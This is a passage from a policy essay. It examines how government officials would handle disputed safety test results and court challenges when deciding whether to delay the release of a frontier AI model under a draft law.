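The NSA could hold the model back for longer than 60 days only by recommending changes that the company couldn't or wouldn't make. If a foreign rival released its model in the meantime, the company would blame those recommendations. The NSA could answer that the company was free to make the changes. Voters would have trouble judging the argument if the recommendations were classified, but the president could read them. An official worried about her job would therefore be concerned mainly with the president's opinion.

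An official facing a disputed result and an impatient president would find it easiest to let the deadline pass. But in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, players still punished those who left the choice to a die roll, which suggests that letting the deadline pass wouldn't protect her completely.

#### A court order

Under Anthropic's draft, the dispute between the testers would probably be enough to get the model released. A Commerce official would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent while the company's evaluator testified that it was not.

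If the official never sued and the model then did harm, people would ask why. She could answer that the evaluator had reported no imminent risk and that she would have lost. The evaluator, the company and the legislators who set the threshold would all be easier to blame. If she had sued and lost, she would get almost no blame, because she would be on record as having tried to stop the model. The judge would be criticised but would keep the job for life. An official who expects a disaster has a selfish reason to sue even when she is likely to lose, though a public defeat would embarrass her in the meantime.

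If Commerce won in court and a foreign rival then released a similar model, Commerce could say that a judge had agreed with it, and the judge could say that the law left no choice. The developer could return to court and argue that its model no longer added to the danger, because anyone could now get the same help from abroad. A court can weigh that argument in public and explain its decision. An official deciding alone might feel the same pressure without admitting that it affected the decision.

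The decision to go to court would still depend on politics. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, and a president who wants American companies to stay ahead could tell him not to sue. Anthropic's draft would then prevent any other agency from suspending the model, even if that agency's own experts believed the testers.
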